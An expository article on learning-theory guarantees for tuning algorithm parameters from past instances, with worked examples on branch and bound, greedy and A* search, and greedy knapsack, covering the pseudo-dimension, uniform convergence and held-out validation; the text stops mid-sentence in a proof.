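# Generalisation Guarantees for Algorithms with Learned Parameters, from Branch and Bound to A* Search

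## Learning an algorithm's parameters from past instances

Data-driven algorithm design means choosing an algorithm's parameters by testing them on past examples of the problems it has to solve. The term also covers the theory of how well those choices work on new problems. Most software for hard computational problems has parameters to set. CPLEX, a commercial solver for integer programs (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers), has 172, according to the journal version of *Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2024). The same paper reports that ParamILS, a program that tunes parameters automatically, made solvers between 2 and 23 times faster.

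An airline that solves a new scheduling problem every day can tune its solver by running it on past problems under many settings and keeping the setting with the best average performance. But that setting may have done well only because of peculiarities of those problems, and may do worse on new ones. Learning theory, which studies how far conclusions from a sample hold for unseen cases, provides bounds on this drop in performance and on how many past problems are enough to keep it small.

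### Where the parameters act

In many search algorithms, such as branch and bound, greedy best-first search and A* search, the learned part controls one small decision that the algorithm makes over and over.

Branch and bound is the standard exact method for integer programs. For a maximisation problem whose variables must each be 0 or 1, the algorithm first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear relaxation. The optimum of the relaxation is an upper bound on the true optimum. If the relaxed solution contains fractions, the algorithm picks a variable and creates two subproblems, one with that variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. It repeats this on each subproblem, which produces a tree. It does not split a node if the node's relaxation has no solution, has a whole-number solution, or has an optimum no better than the best whole-number solution found so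 far. The first version of *Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) works through a packing problem with seven items and a capacity of 100. The relaxation at the root has value 140 and packs half of item 1. Forcing item 1 in lowers the bound to 136, and forcing it out lowers the bound to 135. The algorithm keeps splitting the leaf with the highest bound, and after nine nodes it has a packing worth 133 that no other leaf can beat.

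At each node the algorithm chooses a variable to split on, and learning controls this choice. A common rule scores every candidate variable by the two drops in the bound that splitting on it would cause (4 and 5 for item 1 above) and splits on the variable with the highest score. One such score is (1 − μ) × (larger drop) + μ × (smaller drop), where μ is a parameter between 0 and 1. The value of μ doesn't affect whether the final answer is correct, but it can greatly change the size of the tree and therefore the running time. Solvers make other repeated choices, such as which leaf to open next, and Cheng and Basu (2025) note in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Score-Based Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* that researchers increasingly train neural networks to make them.

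Greedy best-first search (GBFS) looks for a path through a graph, a set of vertices joined by edges that each have a cost. It uses a heuristic function, which estimates the remaining cost from each vertex to the goal. On a road map, this estimate could be the straight-line distance. The algorithm keeps a list of vertices it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the vertex with the lowest heuristic value and adds that vertex's new neighbours to the list, stopping as soon as one of them is the goal. It ignores the cost of the path so far. Suppose one path goes from the start to vertex *a* at cost 1 and then to the goal at cost 5, and another goes to vertex *b* at cost 3 and then to the goal at cost 1. If the heuristic value is 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, GBFS returns the path through *a*, which costs 6, although the path through *b* costs only 4.

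A* search (pronounced "A star") scores each vertex by the cost of the cheapest path found to it so far plus its heuristic value, and it stops only when the goal has the lowest score on the list. On the same graph, with the same heuristic values, A* explores *a* first (score 1) and finds a path of cost 6 to the goal. Vertex *b* has score 4, so A* explores it before accepting the goal and finds the path of cost 4. A* always returns a cheapest path if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the true remaining cost. If the heuristic value of *b* is raised from 1 to 4, the heuristic is no longer admissible. The score of *b* becomes 7, so the goal comes off the list first with score 6, and A* returns the path of cost 6.

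GBFS and A* use heuristic values only to choose which vertex to explore next. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*, therefore treat the values themselves as the parameters, one number for each vertex. People used to design heuristics by hand from domain knowledge, but researchers in fields such as robotics and computational chemistry now learn them from data. Sakaue and Oki warn that learned values may fit the training problems but guide the search badly on later ones.

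### The learning model

The idea of choosing an algorithm to suit the problems at hand goes back to a 1976 paper by Rice, according to the survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012). The statistical theory began with Gupta and Roughgarden's *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2015). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard model of learning from samples. One of the paper's motivating cases was an auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission bought back broadcasting licences from television stations. A greedy rule decided which stations stayed on the air, favouring valuable stations and penalising those that interfered with many others. There are many ways to weigh value against interference, none obviously best, so the designers chose one by trial and error on made-up instances that they thought representative.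 Gupta and Roughgarden's *Data-Driven Algorithm Design* (2020) presents their theorems as an after-the-fact justification of that procedure for sufficiently simple families of rules. *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) lists later applications of the approach, including integer programming and the compression of large data sets.

The model has few parts. An *instance*, written *x*, is one problem given to the algorithm: one integer program, say, or one path-finding task. A *configuration*, written ρ, is one setting of the algorithm's parameters. The *utility function* u_ρ(x) is a number between 0 and H that measures how the algorithm with configuration ρ does on instance *x*. It may stand for running time, tree size, path cost or the value of the solution, so in some applications a high number is good and in others a low one.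 Finally there is a distribution D over instances. D represents the application, and nobody needs to know it or write it down. The tuner has only N training instances x₁, …, x_N, each an independent draw from D. For every configuration there are then two quantities to compare:

- the training average, (1/N) · [u_ρ(x₁) + … + u_ρ(x_N)], which the tuner can compute;
- the expected performance, E[u_ρ(x)] for a new instance *x* from D, which the tuner cares about and cannot compute.

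The absolute difference between them is the *generalisation gap* of ρ. Gupta and Roughgarden ask for a tuning procedure that, for every distribution D, returns a configuration whose expected performance is within ε of the best in the family, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training instances.

The theory requires the cap H. Suppose that one instance in a thousand takes a million seconds to solve. Such instances add a thousand seconds to the expected running time, yet a training set of 100 instances will contain none of them about nine times in ten. With a time-out of one hour, they add at most 3.6 seconds. Practitioners set time-outs anyway, so the assumption is mild.

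If a configuration is fixed before anyone sees the data, averaging over enough instances keeps the gap between its training and expected performance small. Tuning is harder to analyse because the tuner picks the configuration that did best on the data. Balcan's (2020) survey chapter *Data-driven Algorithm Design* describes the extreme case, in which the family is so rich that some configuration has in effect memorised the solutions to the training instances. *Uniform convergence* addresses this by bounding the gap for all configurations at once, so the bound applies however the tuner made the choice, whether by exhaustive search, by a clever program or by hand. The number of instances needed depends on how rich the family of utility functions is, as measured by its pseudo-dimension.

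Worst-case analysis, the usual way to compare algorithms in theoretical computer science, judges an algorithm by its least favourable input, as if an adversary who knows the algorithm picked the instance. Ravichandran (2026), in the thesis *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, describes the data-driven model as restricting this adversary to choosing a distribution, from which the instance is drawn at random. The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it does not require assuming, for example, that inputs are uniformly random, as classical average-case analysis often does. But the designer needs past instances from the same distribution, and the guarantee is weaker than a worst-case one. It covers only average performance, so the tuned algorithm may still do very badly on a particular instance. It also ensures only that the algorithm is close to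 the best configuration in the family, which may itself be poor.

A related line of research gives an algorithm a prediction about its current input. The survey *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) begins with searching for an entry in a sorted list. Binary search on a million entries takes about 20 probes. If a trained model predicts the entry's position, the algorithm can probe there, move outwards in doubling steps until the entry lies between two probes, and then run binary search on that stretch. This takes at most about 2 log₂ η probes, where η is the distance between the predicted and true positions, so a prediction that is 16 places off needs at most about 8. Guarantees of this type bound performance on each input in terms of the prediction's error. Researchers look for algorithms that are near-optimal when the prediction is right (consistency) and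 not much worse than the classical method when it is badly wrong (robustness).

Gupta and Roughgarden's basic model does not predict anything about individual inputs. It uses one configuration for every instance, and its guarantee is statistical. Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2021) draw the same contrast in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* They add that a data-driven designer can still compete with the best worst-case algorithm by adding it to the family of candidates, which does not change their bounds on the number of training instances. Learned heuristic values are a borderline case because each one is a guess about a distance. Sakaue and Oki classify them as data-driven because the values stay the same across instances and the utility function measures the resulting search, whether or not the guesses are accurate.

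### Two small knapsack instances

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a given capacity. A greedy algorithm ranks the items by a score, goes down the ranking, and packs each item that still fits. The score can be an item's value, *v*, which tends to favour large items, or its value per unit of size, *v/s*, which favours compact ones. Gupta and Roughgarden study the family of scores v/s^ρ with ρ ≥ 0, which includes *v* at ρ = 0 and *v/s* at ρ = 1. The utility is the total value packed, and ties in score go to the item listed first.

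Instance 1 has capacity 8 and three items: one of value 6 and size 6, and two of value 5 and size 4. At ρ = 0 the large item ranks first and takes up 6 of the 8 units, leaving no room for either small item, so the total value is 6. As ρ grows, size counts for more in the ranking. Balcan gives the formula for the point at which two items *i* and *j* change places, ρ = log(v_i/v_j) / log(s_i/s_j), which here is log(6/5) / log(6/4) ≈ 0.45. Above that point the two small items go in first and fill the knapsack, for a total value of 10.

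Instance 2 also has capacity 8, with one item of value 10 and size 8 and another of value 5 and size 3. When ρ is below log 2 / log(8/3) ≈ 0.71, the algorithm packs the large item first, which fills the knapsack for a total value of 10. Above that threshold, it packs the small item first, the large one no longer fits, and the total drops to 5.

| ρ | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|
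| below 0.45 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| between 0.45 and 0.71 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| above 0.71 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

As ρ increases, the training average is flat, jumps up by 2, stays flat, and then falls by 2.5. The two textbook rules, ranking by value and ranking by value per unit of size, score 8 and 7.5, while any ρ in the middle range packs both knapsacks perfectly. The average at ρ = 0.44 gives no indication of the average at 0.46.

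The jumps arise because ρ influences the algorithm only through comparisons between scores. A change in ρ has no effect on the run until it flips a comparison, and then every later decision starts from a different position. Gupta and Roughgarden observe that two greedy rules with arbitrarily close values of ρ can run completely differently on the same instance. The same happens in search. In the four-vertex graph above, raising the heuristic value of *a* from just below that of *b* to just above it switches GBFS from the path of cost 6 to the path of cost 4. In branch and bound, a tiny change in the scoring weight can change the variable branched on at the root, and so the whole tree beneath it. Balcan, Dick and colleagues construct integer programs on which such a change turns a tree of constant size into one of exponential size.

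These jumps rule out the usual way of proving a generalisation bound. For many functions in machine learning, a small change in the parameters produces a small change in the output, so a fine grid of parameter values can stand in for the whole continuum. Here, a grid may miss the good region altogether. However, the output is constant between jumps, so the infinitely many values of ρ produce only three different behaviours on these two instances.

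### Three ways to fall short

A tuned algorithm can fall short of the ideal because the training instances were unrepresentative, because the family of algorithms being tuned contains nothing better, or because the tuner failed to find the best member of that family. Adding training instances reduces only the first kind of shortfall.

Suppose that only instances 1 and 2 occur, with equal probability. Expected performance then equals the last column of the table. A tuner who draws two training instances gets instance 1 twice with probability 1/4. Every ρ above 0.45 then has a perfect training average of 10, and the tuner may well choose ρ = 1, whose expected performance is 7.5, giving a generalisation gap of 2.5. With ten training instances, the chance of drawing only instance 1 falls to 1 in 1,024.

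Even the best parameter in a family can fall short of an exact algorithm. Suppose the large item in instance 1 is worth 7 instead of 6. The algorithm now switches from the large item to the two small ones at ρ ≈ 0.83, but it already chooses wrongly on instance 2 once ρ passes 0.71. If the two instances are equally likely, expected performance is 8.5 for ρ below 0.71, 6 between 0.71 and 0.83, and 7.5 above 0.83. An exact algorithm would score 10, and no amount of training data can remove the shortfall of 1.5, which Gupta and Roughgarden call representation error. A larger family can reduce it. For example, they consider algorithms that run several greedy rules and keep the best result. Here, running both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 and keeping the better result scores 10 on both instances. But the larger family is also richer, so the theory requires more training instances to guarantee a small gap.

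A tuner can also overlook the best configuration in the family. Testing only ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 on the original two instances gives averages of 8 and 7.5, so the tuner keeps ρ = 0, although another ρ averages 10. Choosing the configuration with the best training average in the whole family is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). ERM is easy for greedy knapsack because each pair of items swaps order at most once as ρ varies, so it is enough to test one ρ between each two neighbouring values where a swap occurs. For other algorithms, ERM can be intractable even when few training instances are statistically sufficient. *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms* (Sharma, 2026) proves this for several standard algorithms.

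The shortfalls from the sample and from the search add up. Suppose that higher utility is better, that the generalisation gap is at most ε for every configuration, and that the chosen configuration's training average is within γ of the best training average in the family. The training average overestimates the chosen configuration's expected performance by at most ε, and underestimates that of the best configuration by at most ε. The chosen configuration's expected performance is therefore within 2ε + γ of the best in the family. Exact ERM has γ = 0, which gives the 2ε in Gupta and Roughgarden's original result. In their 2020 article, they point out that the argument also covers approximate search, which is useful when exact ERM takes too much computation but a good approximation does not.

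## Counting instances with the pseudo-dimension

The 2ε + γ guarantee requires a generalisation gap of at most ε for every configuration in the family at once. The number of training instances this takes is easiest to work out first for a single configuration, then for a finite list, and then for families with a continuous parameter.

### One configuration, then a list

Suppose a designer settles on one configuration before looking at any data. Its utilities on the N training instances are then independent random numbers between 0 and H, all with the same expectation. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the average of such numbers can stray from that expectation:

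P(|training average − expected performance| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²/H²).

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially as N grows, and it equals δ when N = (H²/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ). With H = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 185 instances. This number doesn't depend on the complexity of the algorithm, so a solver with 172 parameters needs no more instances than a one-parameter rule, as long as all 172 were fixed in advance. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the calculation to estimating the bias of a coin from repeated flips. A fair coin can come up heads 1,000 times in a row, but the probability of such a misleading result falls exponentially with the number of flips.

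Tuning violates the condition, because the tuner chooses a configuration after looking at the data. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be picked. Similarly, suppose 1,000 configurations each succeed on half of all instances, independently of one another, and are tested on ten instances. Any given configuration succeeds on all ten with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%. When that happens, the tuner chooses a configuration with a training average of 1 and an expected performance of 0.5.

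The union bound handles a finite list of M configurations, because the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If N is large enough to keep each configuration's chance of a large gap below δ/M, then with probability at least 1 − δ none of them has a large gap. The guarantee therefore holds whichever configuration the tuner picks and however it picks it. The sample size becomes (H²/2ε²) · ln(2M/δ), which grows only logarithmically with M. With the same H, ε and δ as before, 1,000 configurations need 530 instances and a million need 876.

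### Families with a continuous parameter

A real-valued parameter gives infinitely many configurations, so the union bound gives no finite answer. However, a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, which makes the family finite. Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Data-Driven Numerical Linear Algebra*, use this to get a quick bound for algorithms that approximate large matrices with the help of a learned matrix. A hundred 64-bit parameters have at most 2^6,400 settings, so the formula above gives a sample size of about 222,000 instances. But this figure grows with the number of bits, even if the extra bits never change the algorithm's behaviour. On the two knapsack instances of the previous section, the greedy algorithm has only three behaviours across the enormous number of values a 64-bit ρ can take.

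Seldin explains why it is enough to count behaviours. If each run has a yes-or-no outcome, a finite set of training instances splits even an infinite family of configurations into finitely many groups, and all configurations in a group have the same outcomes on those instances. The tuner can use the training averages to choose between groups, but the averages are identical within a group, so the choice among its members doesn't depend on the data and can't cause overfitting.

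The pseudo-dimension distinguishes families of algorithms for which a union bound over outcome patterns works from those for which it doesn't. N instances allow at most 2^N patterns of yes-or-no outcomes. If a family can produce all of them for every N, the logarithm of the count grows as fast as N, and the union bound gives no useful guarantee however many instances the tuner collects. If the count grows only like a fixed power of N, its logarithm grows much more slowly than N, and the bound works.

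### Shattering

Utilities are numbers rather than yes-or-no outcomes, so the definition compares them with thresholds. A family of utility functions *shatters* the instances x₁, …, x_N if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_N such that, for every subset T of the instances, some configuration ρ has u_ρ(x_i) > r_i for exactly the instances in T. The same thresholds must work for every T. The *pseudo-dimension* of the family, written Pdim, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. When utilities take only the values 0 and 1, the pseudo-dimension equals the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the older measure for yes-or-no functions.

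The greedy knapsack rules with score v/s^ρ shatter a pair of instances. One is instance 1 from the previous section, where the total value is 6 for ρ below 0.45 and 10 above it. The other, instance 3, also has capacity 8. It has one item of value 9 and size 8, one of value 8 and size 5, and two of value 7 and size 4. For ρ below 0.25, the algorithm packs the size-8 item first, for a total of 9. Between 0.25 and 0.60, the size-5 item goes in first and nothing else fits, for a total of 8. Above 0.60, the two smallest items go in, for a total of 14. With a threshold of 8 for instance 1 and 8.5 for instance 3, all four patterns occur:

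| ρ | Instance 1 (threshold 8) | Instance 3 (threshold 8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 6, below | 9, above |
| between 0.25 and 0.45 | 6, below | 8, below |
| between 0.45 and 0.60 | 10, above | 8, below |
| above 0.60 | 10, above | 14, above |

The pseudo-dimension of this family is therefore at least 2. The family cannot shatter instances 1 and 2 together, whatever the thresholds, because it has only three behaviours on them and needs four. This doesn't lower the pseudo-dimension, since one shattered pair is enough. An upper bound is harder to prove because it requires showing that no larger set can be shattered. For a finite family, one follows easily because shattering N instances takes at least 2^N configurations, so the pseudo-dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of configurations, as Gupta and Roughgarden note.

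The number of parameters is a poor guide to the pseudo-dimension. Suppose ρ lies between 0 and 1 and the utility on instance number *i* is the *i*-th binary digit of ρ. Every finite pattern of digits occurs for some ρ, so this one-parameter family shatters arbitrarily large sets and has infinite pseudo-dimension. Sharma proves that a milder form of this occurs in gradient descent, which improves a solution in repeated steps. In the proof, a single step size encodes a number of independent choices that grows at least linearly in H.

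### The uniform convergence theorem

Take any distribution D and any family with utilities between 0 and H. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training instances, every configuration in the family satisfies

|training average − expected performance| ≤ C · H · √((Pdim + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the family or on D. Balcan and colleagues state the theorem in this form. Solving for N shows that a number of instances of order (H/ε)² · (Pdim + ln(1/δ)) is enough for a gap of at most ε. Halving ε quadruples this number. Extra confidence costs little: lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 has the same effect as raising the pseudo-dimension by 4.

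The proof can't apply a union bound directly to the groups of configurations, because the groups depend on the random training instances. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023) handles this in the usual way, by introducing a "ghost sample", a second set of N instances from D that is not used for tuning. If some configuration's training average is more than ε away from its expected performance, its ghost average is probably within ε/2 of that expected performance, so the two averages probably differ by more than ε/2. It is therefore enough to show that such a difference is unlikely.

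All 2N instances come from the same distribution, so tossing a coin for each *i* and swapping the *i*-th training instance with the *i*-th ghost instance on heads leaves the probabilities unchanged. Once the 2N instances are fixed, only the coin tosses are random, and a configuration matters only through its utilities on these instances. The proof groups configurations whose utilities nearly agree, applies Hoeffding's inequality to one list of utilities from each group, and takes a union bound over the groups.

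Sauer's lemma bounds the number of groups in terms of the pseudo-dimension. A family with pseudo-dimension *d* produces at most (eN)^d patterns of above and below on N instances with fixed thresholds, where e ≈ 2.718. For *d* = 3 and N = 100, the bound is about 20 million patterns, out of 2^100 (roughly 10^30) conceivable ones.

Published versions of the theorem differ by a logarithmic factor. Sakaue and Oki give a sample size of order (H/ε)² · (Pdim · lg(H/ε) + lg(1/δ)), where lg is the base-2 logarithm. *Learning accurate and interpretable tree-based models* (2024) also includes the lg(H/ε) factor, but Gupta and Roughgarden leave it out. Both versions are correct, and the one without the factor is stronger.

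The log(1/ε) factor arises when a proof groups configurations at a single resolution. With H = 1, grouping to within ε can take about (1/ε)^d groups, whose logarithm is d · log(1/ε). Chaining avoids this factor by describing each configuration as a coarse approximation plus a series of ever finer corrections. There are few coarse approximations, and although there are many fine corrections, each is small, so its average fluctuates little. Adding up the levels gives a total proportional to *d*. According to *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026), the resulting order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is exact in the worst case for yes-or-no functions.

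For graphs with *n* vertices and learned heuristic values, Sakaue and Oki bound the pseudo-dimension by a constant times n · lg n for GBFS and n² · lg n for A*. The table applies the theorem to these bounds with n = 100, H = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1.

| Algorithm | Pseudo-dimension | Instances, with the logarithmic factor | Instances, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBFS | 664 | about 220,000 | about 67,000 |
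| A* | 66,400 | about 22 million | about 6.6 million |

These numbers give only the scale, since the true constants may well be larger and Colomboni and colleagues did not try to estimate theirs. Even so, collecting 220,000 path-finding problems at one a day would take about 600 years.

The A* figure of 66,400 is also about ten times the bound from counting 64-bit settings. A hundred 64-bit heuristic values have at most 2^6,400 settings, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 6,400. With constants of 1, this count gives the smaller bound for A* on every graph with more than 16 vertices. For GBFS, n · lg n is smaller than the count's bound on any graph of realistic size.

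### The held-out alternative

A designer who only wants to know how well a tuned algorithm will perform can tune on some instances and test the result on others. Because the configuration doesn't depend on the held-out instances, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives its held-out bound in this way. With 185 held-out instances, the designer can estimate the expected performance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The uniform bound requires about 1,200 times as many instances for GBFS and about 120,000 times as many for A*. A designer who only needs to guard against an over-optimistic estimate can use the one-sided form of the inequality, which requires 150 instances.

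Like the uniform bound, this test works for any tuning method. It also works for families with infinite pseudo-dimension, since it depends only on the measured average and the size of the held-out set. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that the held-out instances are usually taken from the training set, which is a drawback when data are scarce.

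The uniform bound adds a guarantee about the selection. A held-out test can show that the chosen configuration has overfitted, but not whether the family contains a better one. A uniform bound rules out serious overfitting in advance, so the 2ε guarantee applies to the configuration with the best training average. Colomboni and colleagues point out that the same data can be used both to select a configuration and to estimate its performance, so the designer doesn't need to set any aside. This is useful when the selection method is a heuristic with no guarantee of its own.

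A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Seldin describes a designer who tests a tuned method on held-out data, dislikes the result, tunes a different kind of method, tests it on the same data and keeps the better of the two. The winner's score is biased because the held-out data influenced the choice. If the designer draws up the list of candidates beforehand, the union bound corrects for this with a modest increase in held-out instances, from 185 for one candidate to 335 for 20. But if the designer keeps adjusting the algorithm in response to the held-out scores, the held-out set becomes a second training set. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the data, is a robust and popular way to waste less data, but Seldin notes that the standard procedure has no theoretical guarantee.

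At realistic sample sizes, the uniform bound is often too loose to be useful. With 1,000 instances and a pseudo-dimension of 664, the formula with C = 1 gives a gap of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer could instead tune on 815 of the instances and use the other 185 to measure the tuned algorithm's performance to within 0.1. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for upper bounds on the error of a prediction rule. With 5,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed rule gave 0.239 and a uniform bound based on the VC dimension gave 0.441. With 200 examples or fewer, the uniform bound was 1, the highest possible error. The comparison somewhat favours Hoeffding's inequality, because these figures use the error on the data that trained the rule, where only the uniform bound strictly applies.

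The held-out test is therefore the better tool for deciding whether to use a particular configuration. The uniform bound is more useful for comparing families, because it shows which ones a tuner can search without overfitting and how quickly the amount of data needed grows with problem size.

### What a large pseudo-dimension implies

Researchers also prove lower bounds on the pseudo-dimension by constructing large shattered sets. Sakaue and Oki construct 96 instances on 100 vertices for which GBFS and A* return a path of length 2 or 3, depending on the configuration. For every subset of the 96, some configuration takes the long path on exactly that subset. Suppose D picks one of the 96 uniformly at random and the tuner has 48 training instances. At least half of the 96 are then missing from the training set, and some configuration takes the short path on every training instance and the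 long path on all the others. Its average path length is 2 on the training set, but its expected path length is at least 2.5. Uniform convergence therefore fails with 48 training instances for any ε below 0.5.

A tuner may still find a good configuration with 48 instances or fewer. In this example, one configuration takes the short path on all 96 instances, so a tuner that always returned it would do perfectly without any data. Khalife and Lodi (2025), in *How hard is learning to cut?*, make the general point that finding a near-best configuration can take fewer instances than uniform convergence does. Lower bounds on the pseudo-dimension therefore mainly concern uniform convergence, and proving that no tuning method can succeed with fewer instances requires a further argument.

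For a learned matrix-approximation algorithm with *p* parameters, Bartlett and colleagues show that uniform convergence needs at least on the order of p/(kε²) instances for small ε, where *k* is the rank of the approximation. Their lower bound for an arbitrary learning procedure is only of order p + 1/ε.

The pseudo-dimension also ignores the size of the differences it counts. If the utility in the binary-digit example were 0.5 plus 0.001 times the *i*-th digit of ρ, the pseudo-dimension would still be infinite, but all utilities would lie within 0.001 of one another, so a single training instance would give a gap of at most 0.001 for every configuration. The *fat-shattering dimension* corrects for this by requiring utilities to be at least a margin γ above or below their thresholds. It is never larger than the pseudo-dimension, and in this example it is zero for any γ above 0.0005. Because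 it takes the margin into account, it yields lower as well as upper bounds on the number of instances. Colomboni and colleagues state their bound, which has no logarithmic factor, in terms of this dimension.

A lower bound concerns the worst distribution, which may be very different from the application's. If an airline's scheduling problem were identical every day, one training instance would be enough to determine the expected performance of every configuration, whatever the pseudo-dimension. Real applications lie somewhere between this case and a uniform draw from a shattered set, but the pseudo-dimension can't be used to tell where because it doesn't depend on D. Measures that depend on the distribution or on the training instances, such as Rademacher complexity, can give smaller sample sizes when the distribution is benign.

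## Performance as a piecewise function of the parameters

The pseudo-dimension concerns utilities as functions of the instance, and these functions aren't smooth in any useful way. In instance 1 of the knapsack examples, the greedy algorithm with ρ = 1 packs two items of size 4 into a capacity of 8, for a total value of 10. If one of them had size 4.01 instead, it would no longer fit, and the total value would drop to 5. For many problems, there isn't even a natural distance between two instances, such as an integer program with 50 variables and one with 60.

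We can avoid this problem by fixing the instance and varying the parameters. For an instance *x*, the *dual function* is u_x(ρ) = u_ρ(x), and the *dual class* is the set of these functions, one for each possible instance. The values are the same as before, but the input is now a real number or a vector of real numbers. Balcan and colleagues (2021) observe that the dual functions of many algorithms have a simple form. The dual function of instance 1 is piecewise constant, equal to 6 when ρ is below 0.45 and 10 when ρ is above it. The dual functions of other algorithms are piecewise linear or piecewise polynomial.

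### One parameter

If an algorithm has one parameter and every dual function is piecewise constant with at most K pieces, then the pseudo-dimension is at most of order log K. Balcan proves this in a few lines in the survey chapter.

Each dual function has at most K − 1 breakpoints, so the dual functions of N instances together have at most N(K − 1), which divide the line into at most N(K − 1) + 1 intervals. Within an interval, none of the N utilities changes, so for any fixed thresholds, every ρ in it gives the same pattern of utilities above and below them. Shattering the N instances requires all 2^N patterns, so 2^N ≤ N(K − 1) + 1. The left side doubles with each extra instance while the right side grows only by K − 1, so the inequality fails once N is greater than 2 log₂ K.

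Instances 1 and 3 of the previous section have three breakpoints in total, which make four intervals, just enough for the four patterns. If every dual function had at most three pieces, three instances would produce at most seven intervals, fewer than the eight needed for all patterns, so the pseudo-dimension could not exceed 2. In the binary-digit family, the dual function of instance *i* has 2^i pieces. No single K bounds the number of pieces for all instances, so the lemma does not bound the pseudo-dimension.

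In greedy knapsack with *n* items, the packing can change only at parameter values where two items swap places in the ranking, and each pair swaps at most once. This gives at most n(n − 1)/2 breakpoints and a pseudo-dimension of order log n.

With 100 items there are at most 4,950 breakpoints, and 2^N ≤ 4,950N + 1 holds only up to N = 16, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 16. With 1,000 items it is at most 23. For a pseudo-dimension of 16 and the same settings as in the previous section, the uniform convergence theorem gives about 1,900 training instances, compared with 67,000 for GBFS on 100 vertices.

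The argument also works when scores change during the run. The maximum-weight independent set problem is to find the heaviest set of vertices in a graph with no two of them joined by an edge. One greedy rule repeatedly takes the vertex with the highest score w/(1 + degree)^ρ, where *w* is its weight, and deletes that vertex and its neighbours. This lowers other vertices' degrees and so raises their scores. But each of the *n* vertices can have at most *n* different degrees, so at most n² combinations of vertex and degree occur, and comparing these in pairs gives fewer than n⁴/2 breakpoints. Since log n⁴ is only twice log n², the pseudo-dimension is still of order log n.

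The proof also works when the pieces are not constant, because it only requires a limit on how often a dual function crosses a threshold. A straight line crosses a given threshold at most once, and a non-constant polynomial of degree *q* crosses it at most *q* times. A function with K polynomial pieces therefore changes sides at most K(q + 1) − 1 times, counting jumps between pieces, and the same argument gives a pseudo-dimension of order log(K(q + 1)).

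### Several parameters

With several parameters, boundaries between regions replace breakpoints. From here on, *n* is the number of parameters. Balcan and colleagues describe a voting mechanism that gives each of *n* people a weight and picks the alternative with the largest weighted total value. At least one person has weight 0 and receives the payments that the mechanism charges the others so that they report honestly. Suppose three residents value a park at 3, 1 and 0 and a pool at 1, 2 and 4, and their weights are ρ₁, ρ₂ and 0. The mechanism picks the park when 3ρ₁ + ρ₂ > ρ₁ + 2ρ₂, or 2ρ₁ > ρ₂. If the utility is the residents' total unweighted value, the dual function is 4 on the park side of the line ρ₂ = 2ρ₁ and 7 on the pool side.

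Their general definition has three ingredients: a class G of boundary functions, each of which labels every point ρ with 0 or 1 according to the side it lies on; a class F of piece functions; and a number *k*. The dual class is *(F, G, k)-piecewise decomposable* if every dual function has the following form:

- *k* boundary functions from G give each ρ a list of *k* labels;
- each possible list of labels has its own piece function from F;
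- the dual function at ρ equals the piece function for ρ's list.

The classes F and G and the number *k* must be the same for every instance, though the boundaries and pieces can differ. For the voting mechanism with *m* alternatives, the pieces are constants and the boundaries are hyperplanes (the analogue of lines or planes in *n* dimensions). One hyperplane separates each pair of alternatives, so k = m(m − 1)/2. For greedy knapsack, the boundaries are breakpoints on a line.

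The main theorem depends on two further numbers, VCdim(G\*) and Pdim(F\*), where the star again means that points and functions swap roles. VCdim(G\*) is the largest number of boundaries from G that can divide parameter space so that every combination of sides occurs. For breakpoints on a line it is 1, because no point lies both to the left of the smaller breakpoint and to the right of the larger. For hyperplanes in *n* dimensions it is *n*. Pdim(F\*) is the corresponding number for the pieces and their thresholds. It is 0 for constants, which never cross a threshold as ρ varies, and *n* for linear functions. Writing V for VCdim(G\*) and P for Pdim(F\*), the theorem states that

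Pdim = O((P + V) · ln(P + V) + V · ln k).

The number of boundaries appears only inside a logarithm, so an algorithm may have very many regions and still generalise from a moderate number of instances.

The proof extends the one-parameter count. N instances with thresholds give at most kN boundaries in total, all in the same parameter space. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of label patterns that a family of functions produces on fixed points. Here the boundary functions are fixed and the point ρ varies, so the proof applies the lemma to the dual class G\*, which gives at most (ekN)^V regions.

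Inside one region, no instance's labels change, so each instance keeps a single piece function. The lemma, now applied to F\*, shows that these N pieces produce at most (eN)^P patterns of above and below their thresholds. Shattering therefore requires

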